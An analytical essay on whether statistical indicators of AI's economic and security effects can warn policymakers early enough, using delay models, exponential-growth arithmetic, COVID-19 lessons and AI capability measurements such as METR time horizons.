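# Will indicators of AI's effects on society appear in time to guide policy?

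## What would it mean for an indicator to come too late?

A societal indicator is a repeated measurement of a condition of society, such as the unemployment rate, the share of national income that goes to workers, or the number of reported cyberattacks. Governments use these indicators to judge when a problem has grown large enough to justify a new law or new spending. Many plans for dealing with artificial intelligence (AI) likewise have officials watch for effects on jobs, security and public life, and respond once those effects appear in the data. But AI systems improve within months, while producing statistics, passing laws and carrying them out can take years, so the evidence that should prompt a response may appear when little time is left for one.

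Consider a government that promises to expand support for displaced workers once unemployment data show that AI is displacing them. It is a reasonable promise. The government avoids spending on a problem that may never arrive, and officials can fit the support to the jobs and regions that lose out. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, recommend something close to it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that policies on work and training can respond to observed job losses, wage changes and productivity shifts, because these are things officials can measure. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.)

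In an imagined example, insurers start using AI to handle claims. For the first few months they only stop replacing staff who leave, and then they cut jobs. Some claims handlers find other work, some retire, and the rest show up in a household survey as people who have no job and want one. The statistical office publishes the survey some weeks later, and economists spend several more months disputing whether AI or a weak economy explains the rise. This whole period is the observation delay, the time from a change in the world to a reliable published sign of it. Next comes the decision delay, the time from that sign to a binding government decision, while ministers draft a bill, the treasury objects to the cost, and parliament votes. The implementation delay is the time from that decision until the measure applies and begins to have an effect, while an agency hires caseworkers and rebuilds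 its payment system.

The length of the observation delay depends on how "reliable" the data must be. One bad month of unemployment is weak evidence, so a government that acts on it shortens the delay but will have more false alarms, which are signals of a change that does not follow. Waiting for a year of bad months reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. The promise in this example also requires evidence that AI caused the job losses, which is harder to get because an unemployment rate contains no information about causes.

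Unemployment is a lagging indicator of displacement, meaning that it moves only after the displacement has happened. A leading indicator moves before the change that officials want warning of. The number of job advertisements for claims handlers might be one, since the insurers stopped hiring before they started firing. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the change being tracked. Unemployment rises after layoffs, but it may well rise before people start missing mortgage payments.

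### The timing condition

Most harms have a point, usually a blurred one, after which they are hard to prevent or reverse. For a claims handler it may come when savings and ordinary benefits run out and the house has to go, or when the search for work no longer seems worth the trouble. Warning time is the time between the reliable sign and that point. Write W for the warning time, D for the decision delay and I for the implementation delay. An indicator is in time only if

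W > D + I

so that the government can decide, and its measure can take effect, before the harm becomes hard to undo.

This formula leaves out the observation delay, O, because the warning time, W, starts after that delay has passed. But a longer observation delay shortens the warning time. If T is the time from the beginning of the change to the point where the harm is hard to undo, then W = T − O, and the condition becomes T > O + D + I.

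Time saved at one stage can make up for delay at another. Suppose, with invented figures, that T is 30 months and the data take 9 months to become convincing, which leaves a warning time of 21 months. If the decision takes 10 months and implementation takes 14, help arrives 3 months late. It would arrive in time if the statistics became convincing 4 months sooner, or if the agency already had its payment system ready and needed only 10 months for implementation. But if the change happens faster and T is 20 months, even instant, perfect unemployment data would come too late, because deciding and implementing take 24 months. The government would then need a leading indicator, which in effect makes O negative, or it would have to do some of the work beforehand.

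Sarma and colleagues attach much the same condition to their advice. Better unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers can carry from job to job take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that starts only when displacement appears will leave people unprotected during the transition. They also concede that responding to observed effects assumes a disruption that unfolds over years. If AI rapidly automated a broad range of office work, retraining might not be enough, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. In practice, T is the quantity officials know least about, and when a change compounds, more of it happens in each month of delay than in the month before.

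Whether an indicator comes too late therefore depends on the harm and the policy. An unemployment figure that comes too late to warn claims handlers before the layoffs, or to retrain them while they still have a wage, may come early enough to extend their unemployment benefits, if an agency already pays those benefits and parliament only has to change how long they last. For school-leavers who would have started out as junior claims handlers, the harm began when the insurers stopped hiring, before the unemployment figure changed.

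A late indicator can still help a government repair harm. Figures on which occupations and towns lost work let it direct compensation, check whether an earlier measure helped, and prepare for losses in other industries. Repair tends to cost more than prevention and may not restore a career, but it is a legitimate use of statistics, and some policies aim only to repair harm.

### Capability, deployment and effect

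How early an indicator moves depends largely on which stage of AI's progress it measures. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once any AI system can do the task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products or workflows, before broad effects appear. The last stage, which they call the onset of societal transformation, comes when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

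Since the stages normally come in this order, measuring one can give early warning of the next. A test showing that an AI system handles claims accurately would come before any insurer bought it, and insurers' spending on such systems would come before the job cuts. How early the warning comes depends on the gap between the stages, which nobody knows beforehand. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of US factories, where productivity gains across the sector trailed first adoption by two to four decades. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and warn decisionmakers not to assume that the historical gaps will hold for AI. The warning seems right, though the two cases measure different gaps, since ChatGPT's user count shows how fast it was deployed but not how long the economic effects take to follow.

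Indicators of earlier stages also give less certain warning. A capability may go unused because of its cost, the law, or errors that no insurer can tolerate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap": results of pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

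For some harms, though, waiting for the last stage leaves no warning time. If an AI model can help someone design a dangerous pathogen, the societal indicator might be a count of victims. Sarma and colleagues argue that such a model is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. They therefore want security policy to respond mainly to demonstrated capabilities, with some allowance for the practical barriers an attacker would face, while labour policy can respond to observed effects.

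### Other ways of dividing the delay

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Milton Friedman (1948) asked how a government might smooth out booms and slumps. He divided the total lag into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. These closely match the observation, decision and implementation delays.

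Friedman noted that the recognition lag could be negative if officials could forecast accurately, but he thought forecasters' record was so poor that he preferred prompt measurement of current conditions. He also saw that a late response can be worse than none, because a stimulus that takes effect after the recovery has begun adds to the swings the government wanted to reduce. He proposed fixing tax and benefit rules in advance, so that tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise without further decisions when people lose their jobs. Such responses have no recognition lag. Ordinary unemployment insurance already works this way, but the promised expansion in the example does not, because ministers must first notice the displacement and then agree to act.

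Friedman's later work shows how much the timing of a leading indicator can vary. He reported that growth in the money stock tended to peak about 16 months before general business did, on average over 18 cycles, but he called the lag "rather variable". The passage is reproduced in *What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags?* (2015), a blog post on monetary policy. An official during one of those cycles could not have relied on 16 months' warning.

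The most recent division of lags concerns AI directly. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) covers robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. Observational lag is the time it takes for deployment and its effects on people's tasks to become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a new legal obligation, a formal review, a funded programme set in motion or the delivery of support. A public statement or a preliminary consultation would not count. Distributive lag is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of help for affected workers and regions.

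| Delay | Friedman's lag | Liu's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Need to recognition | Observational |
| Decision | Recognition to action | Institutional, and part of distributive |
| Implementation | Action to effects | The rest of distributive |

Liu's three lags only roughly match these delays. The institutional lag would end with a formal review, before any binding decision had been made. The distributive lag runs from when effects become measurable to when help arrives, so it covers both the decision and implementation delays. Adding up the three lags would count some months twice.

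Liu argues that job statistics can miss changes in the tasks workers do. In a warehouse, mobile robots can take over moving goods while the staff continue picking, packing and checking. Employment figures stay the same because everyone still has a job, even if hours or wages are already under pressure. The observation delay is therefore longer when measured from the change in tasks than from the first layoff. Faster reporting does not solve this if the statistics leave out tasks. The standard robot statistics, for example, give a world average of 177 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024 but do not record which tasks the robots took over. Liu presents this as a forward-looking argument and acknowledges that direct evidence on the deployment of general-purpose robots is still limited.

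### When waiting makes action harder

So far D and I have been fixed numbers. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason to think they grow. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

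His example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were obvious, but changing the car meant changing many other things that had come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that the two problems go together because a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The same process therefore produces the evidence and makes change difficult. In the timing condition, W shrinks while officials wait, and D + I may be growing.

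Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they prove wrong. Genus and Stirling complain that readers often reduce this to monitoring and a continual search for error, although he also urged keeping several technical options open and managing how far a technology becomes entrenched. Their complaint applies to the government in the example, which has promised to monitor and has done nothing else. Croy criticizes the remedy itself, arguing that if nobody can predict harms early on, nobody can estimate how much it is worth paying to keep a decision correctable either. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because many technologies fall between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and allow partly reliable predictions. A leading indicator would have to work in these intermediate cases.

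Gary Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, puts more of the blame on institutions. He writes that technologies develop ever faster while legal oversight is if anything slowing down, with legislation gridlocked and regulation ossified. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules and others get no meaningful oversight. This is known as the pacing problem. Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, it would remain even if everyone could see the harm from the first day, because D + I could still be longer than T when O is zero.

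The "evidence dilemma" is a newer term for a related difficulty in AI policy. As Bengio and colleagues define it, the dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks and societal effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. Which mistake is worse is a separate question, and the assessment makes no policy recommendations. It reports that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the dilemma to AI companies knowing things about their training data and internal safety tests that outsiders do not. That part of the observation delay comes from non-disclosure, so waiting longer would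 not by itself shorten it.

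## How much warning does a trend give when the change behind it is exponential?

Some harms grow by about the same amount each month, while others grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor over each equal period. A government watching an exponential harm sees very little for a long time and then a great deal at once. For this kind of growth, three numbers determine the warning time.

Let T now stand for the doubling time, the number of months in which the harm doubles. Suppose officials can reliably detect the harm once it reaches size d, and that it becomes hard to manage at size h. After t months from detection, its size is d × 2^(t/T). It reaches h when 2^(t/T) equals h/d, and solving for t gives the warning time:

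W = T × log₂(h/d)

The logarithm is the number of doublings from d to h. If h is eight times d, there are three doublings, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Suppose, using invented figures, that job losses from AI become detectable at 0.5% of all jobs and hard to manage at 5%. That is a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. Suppose also that the government needs 30 months to decide on a measure and put it into effect.

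| Doubling time | Warning time | Compared with the 30 months needed | Warning time if detectable at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 80 months | 50 months to spare | 104 months |
| 7 months | 23 months | 7 months short | 30 months |
| 4 months | 13 months | 17 months short | 17 months |

The break-even doubling time is about nine months. The two shorter doubling times in the table resemble rates that researchers have reported for AI capabilities, but the example doesn't show that job losses would grow as fast.

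Warning time is proportional to the doubling time, T, but depends only logarithmically on the detection threshold, d, and the job losses a country can cope with, h. Halving the detection threshold therefore adds one doubling time, whatever the starting threshold. That is two more years of warning if losses double every 24 months, but only 4 more months if they double every 4 months. In the faster case, officials would have to detect losses of about 0.03% of jobs, an eighteenfold improvement, to get the full 30 months of warning. Doubling the job losses a country can cope with also adds one doubling time.

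Delay also does disproportionately more damage when losses grow faster. In the 30 months after detection, losses that double every 24 months grow from 0.5% of jobs to 1.2%. With a doubling time of 7 months they reach nearly 10%, and with 4 months about 90%. No economy is likely to lose that many jobs so quickly, which is one reason to distrust the simple model when growth is fast.

### Noise and false alarms

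The detection threshold depends a good deal on noise. The US unemployment rate, for example, is estimated from a monthly sample of about 60,000 households. A different sample would give a slightly different rate, and this sampling error makes the published figure move even when true unemployment stays the same.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference...* gives 0.21 percentage points as the threshold for a statistically significant monthly change in the unemployment rate in September 2025, at 90% confidence. The published rate rose from 4.3% to 4.4% that month, so the bureau reported that it had "changed little". If actual unemployment were constant, roughly one measured monthly change in ten would still cross the threshold by chance. From January 2024 to March 2026, only two monthly changes crossed it, about as many as chance alone would produce,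 although unemployment rose over the period.

Real changes in unemployment are easier to distinguish from noise over several months than over one. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) recommends looking for a sustained movement of at least 0.3 percentage points over three months. Between 2023 and 2025, three-month increases were statistically significant in October 2023, June and July 2024, and September 2025. The data are also getting slightly noisier. Between February 2022 and June 2025, the share of households responding to the survey fell from 73.7% to 67.4%, and the smallest one-month change that counts as statistically significant rose from 0.18 to 0.21 points.

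A test of this sort reacts to how fast unemployment rises, not to how many jobs AI has already displaced. For the invented example, we can generously assume that every lost job adds one person to the unemployment count and that nothing else moves the rate. With a 4-month doubling time, total losses reach about 0.7% of jobs before the three-month rise reaches 0.3 points. With a 24-month doubling time they reach 3.6%, because slow growth looks like ordinary drift. The warning time is about 11 months in both cases, so a government relying on this test would lose most of the 80 months that slow growth seemed to offer. Officials could instead compare figures several years apart, but they would then have to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed unemployment in those years.

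Statisticians have better tools for spotting a small, persistent change. One of the simplest is the CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, which factories use to notice that a machine has drifted out of adjustment. Each month the analyst takes the difference between the new reading and its normal level, and divides it by the usual size of the random variation (one standard deviation, or "sigma"). Call the result z. The analyst then updates a running total S:

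new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − k)

and raises the alarm when S passes a limit b. The allowance k makes small random movements drain away. With k = 0.5 and b = 5, a run of readings each one sigma too high would look unremarkable month by month, but each would add 0.5 to the total, and the eleventh would set off the alarm. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that setting k at half the shift one hopes to find gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms.

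A rule that reacts only to single readings more than three sigma from normal gives one false alarm every 370 readings on average when nothing has changed, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a statistical software company. If readings are normally distributed, this rule would need about 44 readings on average to notice a lasting one-sigma shift. SigmaXL calculates that the CUSUM test above needs only 10.4 on average and gives fewer false alarms. Starting the CUSUM total halfway to the limit cuts the average wait to 6.35 readings but raises the test's false-alarm rate slightly, to one every 430 readings.

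Unemployment data would produce false alarms more often than the calculated rate of one in 430 monthly readings, or one every 36 years. The calculation assumes a stable normal level and independent errors, but recessions move the level, and the US survey interviews households for up to four months in a row, so errors carry over from one month to the next.

Raising b makes false alarms rarer and detection slower, and how much the extra months matter depends on the doubling time. A wait of 10.4 months uses up less than half a doubling when losses double every 24 months, but 2.6 of the 3.3 available doublings when they double every 4. These figures are somewhat too high, because the 10.4 months assumes a constant shift, and losses that grow from the same initial size would set off the alarm sooner. A government that expects fast change therefore has to tolerate more false alarms, which it can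 do only if its first response is easy to reverse.

### Where the model fails

The most doubtful step is inferring effects from capability. Even if AI systems double in some measured ability every 7 months, job losses won't necessarily double at the same rate. If losses double only each time the ability grows eightfold, their doubling time is 21 months, and the warning time in the example rises from 23 months to 70. Job losses could also grow faster than capability for a time. Insurers may ignore a claims-handling system for years because it makes too many mistakes, then adopt it within a few months once its error rate is low enough.

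Nor does exponential growth last. As Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, point out about epidemics, each infection leaves fewer people for the virus to infect, so in a finite population growth has to slow. Adoption of a technology often follows a similar S-curve: slow at first, then steep, then flat as it runs out of new users. If losses follow the standard S-curve (the logistic) towards a ceiling K, and T is the doubling time at the very start, the warning time becomes

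W = T × log₂[h(K − d) / d(K − h)]

With a 7-month doubling time and a ceiling of 10% of jobs, the warning time is about 30 months instead of 23. With a ceiling of 6%, it is about 40 months. With a ceiling of 4%, the losses never become hard to manage, so an alarm based on the exponential curve would be false.

The ceiling would be most useful to know when the trend is first detected, but it is almost impossible to estimate from the trend at that point. The growth rates of the curves heading for 6% and 10% then differ by less than 4%, far too little to see in noisy data. Officials would have to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as which tasks AI can do and what it costs.

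Growth can also slow well before any ceiling is visible. Brännström, Sjödin and Rocklöv (2022), in *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections From the Reported Number of Deaths*, fitted a growth curve to Swedish COVID-19 deaths from March 2020. In their equation, infections grow at a rate proportional to N^q, where N is the number of infections so far and q = 1 means exponential growth. They estimated q at 0.58, which means that every tenfold rise in infections makes the doubling time about 2.6 times as long. Anyone who extrapolated the early doubling time would therefore overestimate later infections.

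Some harms, such as an attack with a pathogen designed with AI's help, have no trend to extrapolate. The count of such attacks stays at zero until the first one, which is already unmanageable. The detectable size and the unmanageable size are therefore the same, and since log₂(1) = 0, the formula gives no warning time whatever T is. Years without an attack are also weak evidence of safety. If such attacks occur at random and at a constant rate, ten years without one are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of almost one every three years. If AI is raising the rate, those years are even weaker evidence, because attacks were harder to carry out for most of that time.

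### COVID-19 in spring 2020

The first wave of COVID-19 is a good test of this reasoning because infections grew roughly exponentially for several weeks while governments watched the data. Deaths were among the more reliable figures, but they lagged infections by weeks. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality*, a comparison of 130 countries, puts the average delay at 24 days, with 6 from infection to symptoms and 18 from symptoms to death. Brännström and colleagues use 20.6 days.

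At a doubling time of 4 days, 20.6 days is about five doublings, which suggests that infections grew about 35-fold between the time people were infected and the time they died. Brännström and colleagues show that this calculation gives too high a figure, by a factor of two in one example, because the time to death varies and, during rapid growth, the deaths so far come disproportionately from people who died quickly. Even with that correction, and assuming that 0.8% of infections are fatal, each death corresponded to more than 2,000 infections. Brännström and colleagues estimate that on 25 March the true number of infections was 11 times the reported number in Germany and 123 times in Great Britain.

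Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that many people in government were "really not getting what exponential growth was actually going to mean" (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023*, 2023). He recalled that in mid-March 2020 the UK had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. On Brännström and colleagues' assumptions, 10 deaths would imply more than 20,000 infections.

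On 18 March the chief medical officer sent the prime minister a paper that used the same arithmetic as the warning-time formula. COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of London's 800 intensive care beds, and their number was doubling every five to six days. Going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings, so the paper projected that the beds would run out in 15 days (quoted in UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023).

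Two days later the estimate of T had changed. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), from the modelling group that advised the UK government, put the doubling time for intensive care cases at 3 to 5 days, so three doublings would take 9 to 15 days. Any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect admissions. Even if the government decided immediately, the timing condition could be met only if growth was at the slow end of the range and the measures worked at their quickest. The group thought it very likely that London would exceed its capacity by the end of the month whatever ministers did that day.

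Adding intensive care beds gained little time. *UK predictions for SAGE*, a briefing by House and Hall for the government's scientific advisers, estimated a national doubling time of under 3 days. It expected the health service to run out of intensive care capacity in 10 days with an expansion from 4,000 beds to 7,000, and in 7 to 8 days without it. The 75% increase in beds therefore added only two or three days, close to what the formula gives.

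Models suggest that acting earlier against Covid-19 would have prevented many more deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It adds that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced its advisory restrictions sooner. In simulations of US counties, starting the March 2020 control measures one week earlier reduced reported deaths up to 3 May by 54%, and starting two weeks earlier reduced them by 89%. These simulations assume that people would have complied just as readily when they had less visible reason to.

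The size of these effects is uncertain. The UK's statistics regulator questioned how the Inquiry had presented the 23,000 figure. In reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* acknowledged that the executive summary had left out the model's uncertainty, but maintained that the overall finding did not depend on it. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) worked backwards from dates of death and found that infections that later proved fatal were probably already falling before the full UK lockdown. In Sweden, which never had one, they began to fall only a day or two later. This suggests that milder measures and voluntary caution caused much of the decline, and it weakens the case for an earlier lockdown more than the case for slowing the virus earlier by some means.

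*The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Policy Responses on Excess Mortality* (Agrawal, Cantor and colleagues, 2021) is harder to reconcile with the models. Across 43 countries and all US states, it did not find lower excess deaths in places that issued stay-at-home orders earlier. Places that acted early may have differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that timing was irrelevant. But the timing condition requires only that a measure can take effect soon enough, so a useless measure can meet it.

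By the autumn, England had much better data. One survey tested 86,000 people between 16 and 25 October, which measured infections far more directly than death counts could (Science Media Centre, 2020). Infections were doubling in less than two weeks. Yet England's second national lockdown began only on 5 November. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened the second lockdown or avoided it entirely. Infections doubling at the October rate had time to double at least twice in the month or more between those dates and 5 November.

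## How fast are AI capabilities moving, and how fast do they come into use?

The doubling time that people most often quote for AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a US nonprofit that tests AI systems. It describes growth in the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. An AI system with a two-hour time horizon therefore has about an even chance of completing a job that takes a software engineer two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents (systems that can run programs and take other actions for themselves) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

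### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the measure from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files contains a certain type of program. Speeding up software that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals spent more than 2,500 hours attempting the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts became the task's length. Where nobody had produced a usable time, the researchers estimated one. They then gave each AI system about eight tries at every task, scored the results automatically, and fitted a curve to them:

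p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in early 2025. Over those six years, the time horizon of the best systems doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

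A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. Kwa and colleagues also found that the tasks AI systems complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time, although both lengths doubled at nearly the same rate. If the fitted curve holds at higher reliability, a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies that the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% one. An AI system with a 12-hour time horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person three or four minutes. This is an extrapolation, because METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. Still, the 99% horizon is more useful than the 50% one to an employer who cannot check every result.

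The recent doubling time is shorter than seven months. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, enlarged the task set to 228 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. For the whole period since 2019, it stayed at about 196 days. If the harms from AI grew in step with its capabilities, a doubling time of 131 days instead of 196 would cut the warning time by a third.

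Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper although the models had not changed. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and tasks that few people had tried, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons are less certain than their growth rate, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's speed and another's would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

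By early 2026 METR's test was running out of hard tasks. In January Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, had predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an AI system completes nearly every task, the few remaining failures determine the estimate. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take them. In May 2026 it added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

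METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of them are still growing exponentially, but that AI systems remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. In one test METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train these systems with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to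 apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

### Finished projects and falling costs

A second measure avoids some of these problems because people judge the finished product. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%, and that its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra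 each passed on about 21%.

The score rose sixteenfold in about a year, to 41.3%. That growth rate cannot last, because the score can double only once more before reaching its 100% limit. The projects also exclude work that requires talking to the client or being part of a team. Even so, it is hard to attribute the result only to skill at automatically graded coding exercises.

The cost of a given level of performance has fallen about as quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In Epoch's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That 750-fold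 drop is far larger than the average rate would give.

Users may not spend less as the price of a given level of AI performance falls, because they may buy much more AI or move to better, more expensive systems. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's top researchers run up computing bills of $23,000 a day on coding agents. But for a firm that needs only last year's performance, price is quickly ceasing to be an obstacle.

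### The acceleration in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record that companies usually keep private. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning and other training then teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers often convert the loss into "perplexity", for which lower is also better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

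*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI gave METR for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. The faster trend covers only about nine months, and METR left out OpenAI's newest internal model when it fitted the lines.

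This may not mean that AI is progressing seven times faster. The sample of test code is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Ord's explanation but accepts that it is possible. He also notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens, which affects the score.

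A more ordinary explanation for the jump is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. The break in the trend coincides with a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the slope after February comes from a backlog of improvements and several quick increases in scale, and would flatten once OpenAI had used them up. Nine months of data from one company are not enough to rule this out.

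Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, where much of the recent progress happened. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. In that period, METR's estimated time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. Anyone relying on loss alone would have thought that OpenAI's progress had almost stopped. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a similar curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but listed the omission of reinforcement learning among its drawbacks.

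Broader measures point to a smaller acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

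Another possible cause is the introduction of "reasoning" models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning and work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures accelerated around the time these models appeared. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that this one change may have reached the companies at different times. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and neither company sped up twice. If so, Anthropic's acceleration may be a one-time step up to a faster but steady rate, whereas the pace could keep rising if AI's own research is the main cause. Either way, the evidence is much stronger for a doubling of the pace than for a sevenfold increase.

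### How widely and how deeply people use AI

Diffusion is the spread of a capability into everyday use by firms, governments and people. Measured simply by how many people use it, generative AI has spread very fast. Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 for *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* and found that about 55% used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. By comparison, about 20% of people used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market model came out, and about 30% used the internet at the same stage.

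Those comparisons favour AI somewhat, because a household had to buy a computer, while a chatbot runs on a phone that people already own. Adoption rates also don't measure how much people use the technology. The same survey found that about 37% of people used generative AI for work, but it accounted for only 5.7% of working hours, up from 4.1% nine months before.

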